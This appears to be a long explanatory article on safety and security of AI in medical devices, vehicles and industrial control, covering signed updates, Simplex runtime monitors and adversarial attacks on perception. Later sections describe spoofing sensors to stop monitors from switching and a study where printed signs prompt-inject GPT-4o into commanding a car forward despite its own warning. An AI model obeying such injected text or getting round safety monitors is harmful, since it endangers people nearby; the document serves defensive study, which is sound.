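1. **Build.** Developers review the code, and a server turns it into an update file. A second server can repeat the job independently, and any difference between the two files calls for an investigation.
2. **Sign.** Two employees approve the release. A hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that never gives out the private key, then signs the file's hash together with the pump's model and the version number.
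3. **Deliver.** The file travels over the internet, the hospital network or a USB stick. The route does not have to be secure, since any alteration makes the signature fail.
4. **Check.** The pump verifies the signature, then confirms that the update fits its model and is newer than the installed version. Without the version check, an attacker could send an old, genuinely signed release with a known flaw.
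5. **Install.** The pump waits until no patient is connected, writes the update to a spare area of memory and restarts.
6. **Start.** Under secure boot, a small program in unchangeable memory checks the signature of the next program before running it. That program checks the one after it, and so on. If a check fails, the pump goes back to the last working version.

Someone who steals the private key can get a malicious file past all the checks in step 4, because the file will carry a valid signature and whatever model and version number the thief chose. Secure boot also fails if it relies on the same key. The thief still has to get the file to the pump, so dividing the network still helps somewhat. An attacker who controls the build server in step 1 doesn't need the key, because the maker will sign the malicious code. In 2020, customers of the software company SolarWinds installed properly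 signed updates that contained a hidden way in for intruders.

If someone steals the key a manufacturer uses to sign software updates, the manufacturer has to tell its devices to stop trusting that key, and it needs another trusted key to sign that message. A device with only one built-in key may need a visit from a technician. Uptane, an open standard for vehicle updates, therefore uses separate keys for separate tasks. The manufacturer signs the software with keys it keeps offline and uses an online key to sign instructions about which version each car should install. A thief who has only the online key can't get a computer that checks both signatures to accept new software.

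### Messages inside a vehicle

A car's controllers exchange messages over shared wiring, most often a Controller Area Network (CAN). In the original design, a message has a label identifying its content but no proof of who sent it, so any device on the wire can issue a false command. To authenticate a message, the sender combines it with a secret key and a counter to compute a short tag. The receiver holds the same key, repeats the calculation and discards the message if the tags differ. The counter lets the receiver reject a genuine message that an intruder has recorded and replayed.

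A classic CAN message holds only 8 bytes of data. One common arrangement uses 3 bytes for the tag and 1 for the counter, which leaves 4 for the content. A 3-byte tag has about 16.8 million values. An intruder who sent 1,000 guesses a second would need about 4.7 hours on average to get one accepted, and the receiver would have rejected millions of messages by then. Newer versions of CAN carry longer messages, which leaves room for longer tags.

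A valid authentication tag shows that a message came from a device with the right key, but the content may still be false. If a sticker fools the camera's model, the camera unit will send the wrong answer with a valid tag.

### Models, training data and AI agents

Makers can sign a model file as they sign other software, so that a device rejects a swapped copy. Some common model formats can contain code that runs when someone opens the file, so careful developers use formats that hold only numbers. A signature does not protect against a backdoor that the model learned before the maker signed it.

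Raff and colleagues recommend digitally signing each training record together with its label. An attacker would then have to tamper with records before they are signed. That would affect only new records, so the developer could return to an earlier, clean collection. Having several people label each scan also makes a dishonest labeller easier to spot.

AI agents are programs that use a model to choose and carry out actions, such as booking appointments. Stronger authentication does not stop an agent from following an instruction hidden in a letter, because the agent acts under its own valid login. Least privilege, which means giving the agent only the permissions it needs, limits the harm. If an agent can read referral letters but has no permission to change prescriptions, a malicious letter can't make it change one. A doctor who lends an agent their own login gives it all of their access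 and makes it hard to tell afterwards which of them acted. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to log AI activity under a separate identity.

### Equipment that is hard to patch

Operators can't fix a flaw in a component they don't know they have. A component inventory, or software bill of materials, lists each piece of software in a product and its version. The US FDA's guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) cites URGENT/11 and SweynTooth, two sets of flaws in widely used components that raised safety concerns across a broad range of devices. A hospital with good inventories can search them for such a component without asking every maker. For products with built-in AI, CISA and ASD's ACSC want suppliers to disclose where the models come from and where they run.

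Finding a flaw is often easier than fixing it. SecurityWeek reports that the median time to patch a flaw fully rose from 32 days to 43 in 2025, while attackers' use of AI has helped cut the time available to patch from months to hours. Medical devices and industrial controllers can take much longer to patch. A scanner or a programmable logic controller (PLC) may run for 15 or 20 years, long after the supplier of its operating system stops issuing fixes. The hospital usually has to wait for the scanner's maker to test a patch, because a faulty one could affect patients. A PLC may control a process that stops for maintenance only once a year, and even a small delay in its responses can shut down the plant. Some older controllers lack the computing power to check a digital signature, and some industrial protocols have no login.

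Operators therefore restrict access to the device. They can put an old scanner on its own part of the network and let it exchange data only with the image archive. A filter in front of the scanner can block traffic that would trigger a known flaw. Many PLCs have a physical key switch that prevents changes to their program until someone on site turns it.

Some intruders will get in anyway. Operators copy their logs to a separate computer so intruders can't erase them, and keep offline backups so they can restore a known good state. CISA and ASD's ACSC also recommend logging the inputs and outputs of AI components and keeping a way to return to conventional automation or manual control. Restoring the software won't repair a model that has retrained on false readings, so the backup should include an earlier model and its data.

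AI can make old equipment harder to isolate. A maintenance model needs readings from controllers that may never have had an outside connection, and some newer devices with built-in AI need the internet to work. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest asking suppliers whether a product can run on site without a permanent connection. If it can't, the utility has to decide whether better maintenance forecasts are worth opening a new route to a controller it may not be able to patch.

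## The case for containing a model that has been fooled

Functional-safety engineers assume that some attackers will get past the logins and fool the model, just as they assume that any valve, sensor or human operator in a plant can fail. They aim to reduce the risk of harm to a level society will tolerate, so a wrong answer from a model worries them only if it can lead to an injury.

There are good reasons not to rely on the model. The National Academies conclude that perception systems built with machine learning "will never be perfect", partly because no training set covers every situation, and proofs of robustness cover only narrow kinds of change. The National Academies call the gap between these models' error rates and the failure rates required of critical systems "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone".

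Containment also works whatever the cause of the error. A cap on a pump's dose protects equally against a poisoned training record, a hidden instruction or an ordinary bug, as long as the attacker can't change the cap. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that engineers don't have to verify the safeguard again each time developers change the model, and that a more complex model doesn't make the safeguard harder to verify.

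### Limits, second sensors and plausibility checks

The simplest safeguard is a hard limit on commands. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives the example of a pump that lets patients dose themselves with morphine after surgery. Nobody can verify what a patient in pain will do, so the pump has to be safe however often the patient presses the button. Suppose each press delivers 1 mg and the pump then ignores the button for 10 minutes. The patient can't receive more than 6 mg in an hour, whether the patient or an AI system presses the button.

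The limit must be enforced by separate software or hardware that the model cannot alter. An instruction telling a language model never to exceed 6 mg is not a hard limit, because a prompt injection might override it. Limits stop only extreme commands. A frail patient could be harmed by 6 mg an hour, and an attacker who knows the limit can stay just below it.

Independent sensors and records can catch some errors that fall within the limits. A sticker that makes a camera's model miss an obstacle does not change a lidar unit's distance readings. In a hospital, ordinary software could copy a patient's allergies directly from the medical record and show them beside the AI's summary of a referral letter. If an instruction hidden in the letter corrupted the summary, the doctor would still see the allergies.

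Plausibility checks test whether an output is consistent with the other information a system has. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, describes checks against maps and earlier video frames. For example, a car can keep a record of a road sign it detected a moment ago, and grid software can test whether its measurements fit the physics of the network.

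### How the Simplex design works

Engineers sometimes can't tell whether a command is correct, but they can often tell whether the system could still recover after carrying it out. The Simplex design relies on this difference. It pairs a capable controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that engineers have verified:

1. Before the system enters service, engineers work out the recoverable region, the set of conditions from which the simple controller can always bring the system back to safety.
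2. In normal operation, the advanced controller, which may be an AI model, proposes a command.
3. A monitor measures the state of the system and predicts where the command would take it.
4. If the result lies inside the recoverable region, the monitor lets the command through, even if it looks odd.
5. If the result lies outside the region, or no command arrives in time, the monitor disconnects the advanced controller and the simple one takes over.
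6. In many versions, the advanced controller gets control back once the system is well inside the region again.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the simple controller only has to keep the system safe or return it to safety, not do the advanced controller's job. For a delivery robot, staying safe might only require braking.

The monitor has to act early. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can save it. If v is the speed, a the braking power and t the delay before the brakes respond, the distance needed to stop is:

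d = v²/(2a) + vt

At 100 km/h (27.8 metres per second), with braking of 8 metres per second squared and a delay of 0.1 seconds, the stopping distance d is about 51 metres. A monitor that waits until the car is 40 metres from the wall will brake too late to prevent a collision.

The calculation also depends on the equipment behaving as expected. If a wet road halves the braking power, the car needs about 99 metres to stop, and a monitor still set for 51 will act too late to prevent a crash. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how a system behaves, so that the original Simplex design no longer works.

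Aviation has used similar arrangements for decades. The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated main flight controller and a simpler one based on the Boeing 747's controller, which had been in use for over 25 years when Sha described the arrangement. The main controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range that the simpler one can handle. The main controller can also be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 during a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. A monitor detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

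Researchers have since adapted the design for neural networks. In the original version, the simple controller stayed in charge after a takeover. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) added a way to hand control back and retrain the network, and one of their test cases was an artificial pancreas. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replaced the advance proof of the backup controller with checks during operation, so engineers can use backups that work well but are hard to verify. The standards body ASTM (2021) published a standard practice for drones that use unverified functions in this way, and one of its examples is a machine-learning autopilot.

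### Two tests on real equipment

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built the design twice. Their first system balanced a pole on a rotating arm, with a small neural network as the advanced controller. The monitor computed an instability index every 2 milliseconds:

index = xᵀPx

Here x lists the angles and speeds of the arm and pole, and P is a table of numbers chosen so that an index below 1 means the simple controller can still recover. The monitor switched to the simple controller when the index reached 1 and switched back only when it fell below 0.1, which kept the system from switching rapidly back and forth. When someone pushed the pole hard, the network made the disturbance worse, and the simple controller brought the pole back under control.

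A monitor's most dangerous error is to classify an unsafe state as safe. The researchers varied their model of the equipment by 5% and found no such states, though they acknowledge that sampling can't guarantee none exist. They also left out the prediction in step 3 because the system had little time to spare and their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious.

The second system, a rover with a top speed of about 3 metres per second, drove along a corridor. Its monitor used only lidar. As the rover approached an obstacle, the monitor capped its speed at 1.5 and then 1 metre per second, and finally stopped it until a person approved a restart. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds.

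In another test, a simulated intruder doubled the speed commands from the rover's neural network. The monitor slowed the rover near the walls, and it finished the course without a collision. This is useful evidence that a monitor can limit the harm from an attacker who controls the AI, but it doesn't show what happens when someone falsifies the sensor readings. The network steered by the same three lidar distances that the monitor used, so a false distance would have misled both.

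### Why an attacker breaks the arithmetic

Suppose an attack fools a model in 10% of attempts, and a separate check misses 5% of attempts. If the two fail independently, the share that gets past both is:

0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 0.5%

But if every attempt that gets past the check also fools the model, 5% of attempts succeed, rather than 0.5%. The true rate could be anywhere between the two, or below 0.5% if the check catches attempts that fool the model more often than it catches others. An attacker needs about 140 unrelated attempts for an even chance of at least one success at 0.5%, but only about 14 at 5%.

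Even a 5% failure rate can understate the risk, because it is an average over many different attacks, and an attacker who finds one that works can keep using it. If that attack works every time, the failure rate for the next attempt is close to 100%.

Reliability calculations were designed for parts that wear out or break by chance. An attacker may wait to disable a valve until its backup has failed, or look for one cause that disables both. Safety engineers already worry about shared causes even when there is no attacker. *GURU* (2026) reports that in the digital controls of nuclear plants, the main concern of this kind is a software fault present in every identical copy, and the established defence is to use different designs. It also reports that the US nuclear regulator expects physics-based models in roles that matter for safety.

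Two copies of one image model therefore provide almost no independent protection. Two different models may not provide much either, since an adversarial example made for one often fools the other too. A camera and a lidar unit are better because they rely on different physics. The designer still has to look for anything they share, such as a network connection, a power supply or the software that combines their readings.

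The monitor is a particularly attractive target. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), which concerns mobile phone networks, argues that existing guarantees for Simplex assume the monitor's measurement errors are either zero or random. Engineers can add a margin for random errors and estimate how often it will be too small, but an attacker who controls the measurements can keep the monitor from switching at all.

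In the braking example, suppose an attacker makes the distance sensor add 20 metres to every reading. The monitor brakes when the reading falls to 51 metres, but the obstacle is only 31 metres away. The car hits it at about 64 km/h, even though the monitor, the simple controller and the brakes all work as designed.

Researchers have begun to design monitors for this threat. If three sensors measure the same distance and an attacker can falsify only one, the monitor can reject the reading that disagrees with the other two. With two sensors, the monitor can detect that they disagree but not which one is wrong. For such cases, Tan, Ong and colleagues (*Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, 2024) work out every state that could explain the readings and choose a command that is safe in all of them. For example, if one sensor puts an obstacle at 30 metres and the other at 80, the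 car brakes as if the obstacle were at 30.

This method has limits. Tan and colleagues proved their results for linear systems, which have relatively simple equations. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) extends the approach to more realistic systems, but its guarantee holds only if the unattacked sensors reveal enough about the true state and a safe command exists at each moment. Sometimes there is no safe command, for example if one possible state calls for hard braking and another has a lorry close behind. Older designs are more exposed, and the paper cites research on stealthy sensor attacks that deactivate existing safety filters.

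The monitor and the simple controller also need protection from intruders. Sha lists three properties that engineers must verify: faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple part, the simple part always runs on time, and it works correctly despite the faults the design assumes. The assumed faults have to include deliberate ones. On the rover, Nesti and colleagues ran the neural network and the monitor in separate compartments of one computer and gave the monitor's side no internet access.

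### The 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology

In December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC published guidance on AI in OT with seven partner agencies from the US, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies warn that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and language models can produce plausible but false information.

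The guidance does not warn against all machine learning. It lists small predictive models inside local controllers among the established or potential uses of AI, and one of their tasks is to help maintain a known safe state. A small model that takes a few sensor readings as input is much easier to test than a language model that accepts any text.

For AI that does influence equipment, the agencies recommend, but do not require, several kinds of containment. Operators should set thresholds at which a process stops relying on AI. They should add the ways the AI can fail, and instructions for bypassing it, to their existing safety procedures. Staff should learn to check its outputs against other evidence, including vibration, temperature and their own senses.

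The agencies also want operators to limit how far AI can control equipment without human approval. Human approval works best for slow decisions. For example, an engineer can use the plant's usual process for approving changes to review an AI's recommendation to replace a generator part. The agencies warn in their guidance that when AI controls equipment directly, a problem can escalate before anyone notices it.

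People are also an imperfect check. Operators who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to run the plant without it, and clinicians who review AI outputs can come to trust them too much. False alarms add to the problem. A detector that checks a process once a minute and raises a false alarm in only 0.1% of checks will produce about 526 false alarms a year. If one real attack happens that year, an operator who has dismissed hundreds of alarms may dismiss that one too.

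### When the fallback becomes the target

Critics object that a fallback gives attackers a new way to cause disruption. *From bits to atoms* reports that false laser signals can create phantom obstacles in lidar data, and that some systems enter a safe mode when the perception software has low confidence. An attacker may therefore be able to stop a vehicle without making it misidentify anything. In 2023 protesters in San Francisco used a cruder method, disabling driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets.

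A false stop is usually much less harmful than a collision, but a car could stop on a railway crossing or block an ambulance, and shutting down a water plant can leave people without water. An attacker who triggers many false stops may also lead the operator to make the monitor less sensitive or turn it off. Operators face the same pressure when false stops happen without an attack. Nesti and colleagues kept the rover's side safety zones small because larger ones would have stopped it too often in a corridor two metres wide.

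Designers have to decide how many sensors must report danger before the system stops. The table covers the case where the attacker has to falsify each sensor separately.

| The system stops when danger is reported by | Sensors to falsify to hide a real danger | Sensors to falsify to force a false stop |
|---|---|---|
| Its only sensor | 1 | 1 |
| Either of two sensors | 2 | 1 |
| Both of two sensors | 1 | 2 |
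| At least two of three sensors | 2 | 2 |

With two sensors, the designer can make either attack harder, but not both. A third sensor helps with both, at extra cost. The method of Tan and colleagues, which prepares for every possible state, resembles the second row when its two sensors disagree. It protects well against collisions, but one false reading may make the car brake.

A graded response reduces the damage from false alarms. The rover slowed down before it stopped. Similarly, the National Academies recommend that if a car can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, it should slow down and move closer, which may allow it to recognise the object. Operators can also authenticate remote stop commands, so that an intruder can't halt a whole fleet with one message, and they can decide in advance who will restart the vehicles.

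Some systems have no simple way to stop. A fixed-wing aircraft can't halt in mid-air, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest that its backup controller fly it in safe circles. This gains time, but the aircraft still has to land before it runs out of fuel.

### Driverless cars and the limits of simple backups

A power company can often keep AI out of its safety decisions, because conventional controllers and mechanical relief valves handled safety before AI was introduced. A driverless car has no such fallback for much of what it does. The National Academies observe that safeguards themselves often depend on learned perception. For example, a car designed for daytime motorway driving may use computer vision to check for fog, and that check can also be wrong.

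Supporters of containment reply that a car can still keep AI out of some decisions. A lidar unit can detect a solid object in the road without identifying it, and Nesti and colleagues note that certified lidar technology does not necessarily need machine learning to process its data. A simple monitor could then brake for anything solid in the car's path, including a pedestrian the camera's model overlooked because of a sticker.

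A monitor that looks only for obstacles would not protect a car against a sticker that hides a stop sign. If the road ahead is clear, the monitor would not brake until another car crosses in front, which may be too late. A map could supply the missing sign, but not a temporary one or the colour of a traffic light. Lidar distances also cannot show whether a pedestrian at the kerb is about to step out. The car still depends on a learned model for these decisions, so its safety depends partly on how hard that model is to fool.

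## Do attacks shown in research work on vehicles on the road?

Researchers have fooled driving models in the laboratory many times, but there is much less evidence that these attacks work on actual cars. On the road, the camera keeps moving, other sensors cover the same scene, and later stages of the software may correct a mistake before it affects the steering or brakes.

### Early experiments with signs and road markings

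The standard example is still a 2018 experiment in which Eykholt and colleagues put stickers on a stop sign and fooled a research model, not the software in a commercial car. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites it as evidence that malicious attacks can disrupt the perception of autonomous vehicles. Two attacks on stop signs from that period, RP2 (2018) and SIB (2019), also fooled research models and not commercial software. Both could make a model overlook a real sign or detect one that wasn't there.

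Other teams did test attacks on cars. In 2019 Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese company Tencent, used stickers on the road to send a Tesla using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, into the oncoming lane, according to FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road*. The team also gained remote control of the steering, but through intrusion rather than manipulation. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel later projected images of people, road signs and lane markings onto a street and its surroundings. A Tesla and a Renault responded by swerving, slowing or stopping.

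These demonstrations involved only one or two cars each, so they could not show how common the weakness was.

### A test of four commercial cars

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports the first large test on commercial cars. The researchers borrowed or rented four recent models that read traffic signs through a windscreen camera and display them to the driver. The four came from a list of five: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, the researchers did not reveal which four they tested or which result belongs to which car.

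The researchers chose three published attacks that had already transferred from one research model to another: RP2, SIB and a 2022 attack called FTE. They used the versions that hide a real sign. None of the original code was public, so they rebuilt the attacks and checked that the rebuilt versions worked about as well as the originals. They relied on transfer attacks, as a real attacker would probably have to, and designed the stickers on two freely available models.

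Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read 25 mph speed limits (one car did both), which made five functions to attack. With three attacks and two design models, there were 30 combinations to test. The researchers tried each combination three times, driving at 5 mph towards a sign on an empty rooftop car park in afternoon sun. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

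In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack never worked. It worked all three times in the other two, both against stop-sign recognition in the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for attacks transferred between models.

The published transfer rates were also a poor guide to which attack would work. RP2 transferred only 18.9% of the time in the original research, yet one version fooled a car on every attempt. FTE transferred 89.8% of the time, and its developers reported success against a commercial car, but it fooled none of the four cars tested.

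The result is reassuring about cars in general, but the stop-sign function of the car that failed was easier to fool than most research models. Wang and colleagues could not establish why. The manufacturer may have tuned the software to avoid false alarms, or may still have been using an older design. The researchers reported their findings to all four manufacturers.

Three attempts per combination is a small sample, since an attack that works one time in three would fail all three attempts about 30% of the time. The researchers explain that they had to change the signs by hand and circle back for every run, so 30 attempts per combination would have taken at least 10 hours per car, with the light changing throughout.

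The low speed probably also helped the cars. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so at the higher speed its camera has far fewer chances to detect a sign that an attacker is trying to hide.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. That seems generous, because the figure includes every car sold by the five brands on the list, even though they did not test every model and tested no cars from one of the brands.

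The test also measured what the car displayed, not how it drove. An attentive driver can still see a stop sign that the dashboard fails to show. The risk is greater in a car that responds to signs by itself.

### Cars that remember signs

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars' memory of signs was part of the explanation. They showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past where it had stood. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present in every trial. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for at most three seconds, but these cars kept it until they had passed the sign's location.

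This makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. Suppose a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and an attack works 90% of the time at each. To hide a real sign, the attack has to work all ten times. To make a false sign appear, it only has to work once:

hiding: 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35, or 35%

appearing: 1 − 0.1¹⁰, or almost exactly 100%

Even a poor attack that works only 10% of the time at each chance would make a false sign appear in 65% of approaches.

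The chances aren't independent, because two camera frames taken a moment apart are almost identical. A sticker that works at 20 metres will probably also work at 19. Hiding a sign throughout an approach can therefore be easier than this calculation suggests.

Wang and colleagues' own measure uses the success rate at different distances. They divide the approach into n stretches and write f₁ to fₙ for the share of frames in each stretch in which the attack works. If d is the distance at which the car first detects an unaltered sign, v its speed and t the time it needs to memorise a sign, the estimated success rates are:

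hiding: (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(d/(nvt))

appearing: 1 − ((1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₙ))^(d/(nvt))

For an appearing attack, f is the share of frames in which the false sign appears. The car travels vt while it memorises a sign, so it has d/(vt) chances to memorise one over a distance d.

In a white-box test on a research model, the RP2 attack hid the sign in all or nearly all frames between 20 and 30 metres away, and in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. The average over six distance ranges was 56.8%, but if the car gets one chance to detect the sign in each range, multiplying the six rates gives a 0.65% chance that the sign stays hidden throughout. Wang and colleagues averaged their measure over several speeds and memorisation times and got 6.6%.

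| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the four cars | Average share of frames in which the sign was hidden (white-box, research model) | Estimated success once memory counts (same test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 | 47.5% | 5.2% |

SIB also has a version that makes a false sign appear. It fooled the research model in about a third as many frames as the version that hides a sign, but its estimated success is 87.6%, nearly twice that of the hiding version. When the researchers transferred both versions to six other research models, estimated success was 64.2% for the false sign and 12.4% for the hidden one.

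False signs may therefore be the bigger danger, since a car that brakes for a false stop sign on a fast road could be hit from behind. However, Wang and colleagues did not test false signs on the four cars, so this prediction is based on the formula and on research models.

Remembering signs also cannot fully explain why the cars resisted the hiding attacks, because the one car without this memory resisted every attack and the car that failed had it. Differences between the carmakers' models and the research models probably matter too.

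Because of this asymmetry, a carmaker's defence against hidden signs needs to work only once during an approach, while a defence against false signs has to work every time. The certified patch defences described earlier might therefore help most with hidden signs.

In other driving functions too, an attack can fool a model without affecting the car. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites research in which attacks made a detector miss objects more than 70% of the time but had no effect on the complete driving system. It also cites a successful attack, in which altered patches of road surface made an automated lane-centring system leave its lane before a driver would have had time to react.

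### False distances

Stickers mainly affect what a camera's model recognises. Other attacks change how far away an object seems or whether a sensor detects it.

A lidar unit sends out a laser pulse and times the echo. If the echo returns after t seconds and c is the speed of light, the distance is:

distance = ct/2

A lidar pulse takes about 200 nanoseconds to return from an object 30 metres away. If an attacker's laser pulse reaches the sensor after 100 nanoseconds, the sensor records a point at 15 metres. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) explains that such spoofing is hard to recognise because the false pulse arrives through the same physical channel as a real echo, and the attacker doesn't touch the sensor or its data. Petit and colleagues had already shown in 2015 that cheap laser equipment could add false objects this way.

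Later attacks do more than create false obstacles. Many self-driving systems find their position by comparing lidar data with a detailed map. In road tests, *SLAMSpoof* (2025) used false laser signals to shift the position estimates of all three positioning programs it tested by more than 4.2 metres, which is wider than a typical lane. In controlled outdoor tests and simulations, *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used only flat mirrors to redirect the lidar's beams, which could create a false obstacle or hide a real one.

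These errors don't always cause a crash. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks whose title is short for "systematisation of knowledge", traces the steps from a false reading to an accident. An attack that removes an object from lidar data causes a collision only if the attacker sustains it, the target is close and moving, and the car relies mainly on lidar when it combines data from its sensors.

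Radar works better than many cameras in rain, fog and poor light, but it depends on radio waves bouncing back from the target. Researchers hid a vehicle from a radar detection system by attaching two 3D-printed objects with metal foil to the vehicle, according to the University at Buffalo (2024).

Stereo cameras estimate depth in much the same way as a pair of eyes. A nearby object appears at noticeably different positions in the left and right images, and a distant one at nearly the same position. If f is the focal length in pixels, B the gap between the cameras and s the shift in pixels between the two images, then:

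distance = fB/s

If two cameras with a focal length of 1,000 pixels are mounted 0.3 metres apart, a car 30 metres away shifts by 10 pixels between their images. The software measures this shift by finding the same detail in both images, which works well on ordinary surfaces. But if the back of the car has identical stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, shifts of 5, 10 and 15 pixels all seem to match, and these correspond to distances of 60, 30 and 20 metres. If the software picks 15 pixels, it may brake because the car seems 10 metres closer than it is.

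University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports a test of this weakness, published in September 2026. The researchers, working with two Japanese universities, projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system in the vehicle behind underestimated the distance to part of it by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The researchers found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models.

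The team tested the attack in simulations and with a real vehicle at a controlled site. The university's account gives no success rates, so it is hard to say how reliable the attack is. Repetition alone may not be enough to distort the distance estimate. In *DepthVanish* (2025), a patch with a simple repeated pattern was 7 metres away, and the system estimated 7.1 metres. More elaborate attacks have done better. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes a surface texture that can blend an obstacle into its background. When the researchers ran the texture through a full driving system, the system missed obstacles and planned faulty paths.

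A striped fence can cause the same error without an attacker, so carmakers have a reason to fix the problem even if they doubt that anyone will exploit it. The Florida team changed the conventional software to recognise repeated patterns and avoid choosing the wrong match, and modified the AI models to respond differently to such patterns. These changes address the cause and seem more promising than training a model on more examples of stripes.

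### When several sensors help

A car can check one sensor against another, an approach called sensor fusion. In early fusion, the software combines the raw data and then looks for objects. In late fusion, each sensor's software produces its own list of objects, and another program matches the lists.

Fusion helps most when an attack exploits something that only one sensor measures. A picture of a person projected onto the road has no height, so lidar should detect no object standing there. Fusion is much less useful against a false speed limit, because a printed sign is a solid object and neither lidar nor radar can normally read the number on it. Many ordinary cars don't use fusion to read signs. Wang and colleagues found 13 leading US brands that offer camera-based sign recognition, and 12 of them mention only the camera on their websites or in their manuals.

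The software must also handle disagreement between sensors sensibly. If it nearly always trusts lidar over the cameras, an attacker only needs to fool the lidar. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) warn in *SoK*, a review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, that the rules for reconciling sensor readings can become the weak point.

One object can also fool several sensors at once. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) describes 3D-printed objects whose shape alters both the camera image and the pattern of laser echoes. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time across different types of object and methods of combining camera and lidar data. UC Irvine reports two of the physical tests, one with a miniature traffic cone and one with a rock-shaped object in front of a car fitted with lidar and a camera. Neither sensor's model identified the altered objects.

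*Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on lidar, describes a further design that also targets radar. It combines smooth metal to deflect radio waves, a coloured patch to mislead the camera and reflective properties that interfere with the lidar's laser. To hide a vehicle, the attacker has to place such objects at specific positions and angles. This is possible for a parked car but would be much harder in moving traffic.

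An attacker can also use a separate method for each sensor, as long as the false readings agree. Khan and colleagues did this only in a digital simulation. They combined an infrared laser aimed at the camera with false lidar signals to create a phantom object that the fusion software accepted with high confidence.

It is unclear how much sensor fusion protects vehicles in practice. Most of the 48 studies attack a single sensor, and few examine fusion, even though many advanced driving systems depend on it. A second sensor almost certainly defeats some simple attacks, but research on multi-sensor attacks shows that it does not defeat every attack. That research provides little evidence of how often an attacker could succeed on a real road.

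### Signs that give orders

Some newer driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and can explain its decisions in words. Developers hope these models will apply common sense to unusual situations. Because the models can also read, an attacker may be able to carry out a prompt injection with a printed sign.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested an attack on DriveLM, a research system that asks a model a series of questions about the road and then what the car should do. In one scene, pedestrians are crossing in front of a stationary car, and the right decision is to keep braking. The researchers edited the image to include a sign with an instruction on it and counted how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

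The attack succeeded 81.8% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-4o, and did equally well on images that the researchers had not used to design the signs. Against InternVL, a smaller and freely available model, it succeeded about 55% of the time on the images used to design the signs and 51% on the new ones. But InternVL gave the attacker's chosen answer on 33% of the new images even without a sign, compared with 2% for GPT-4o, so much of InternVL's apparent vulnerability was due to poor driving rather than the attack.

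In some scenes, GPT-4o ignored a simple sign but obeyed one with the same text in different colours, so the researchers used a program to search for effective wording and colours. Wording mattered more than colour. When the aim was to make the car drive on, signs with well-chosen words in plain lettering worked on GPT-4o 66% of the time, and signs with the best combination of wording and colours worked 84% of the time.

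The researchers then printed signs and tested them on a small robotic car in a hallway, with a second robot blocking its path. GPT-4o wrongly generated a command to move forward in 4% of cases without a sign, 88% with a sign on the other robot and 93% with a sign beside it. The rates for InternVL were 17%, 54% and 42%. In one case, GPT-4o's output included a warning that the car might hit something if it moved forward, but still gave the command because the sign suggested that it was safe.

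These rates are weak evidence about cars on sale. The DriveLM results come from sets of still images, where one wrong answer counts as a successful attack. Even the hallway rates describe the model's answers to individual photographs. A real car receives many frames a second and might have a separate braking system that a sign can't influence. Burbano and colleagues also used general-purpose models rather than ones a carmaker had trained and tested for driving, and assumed the attacker knew the instructions given to the model.

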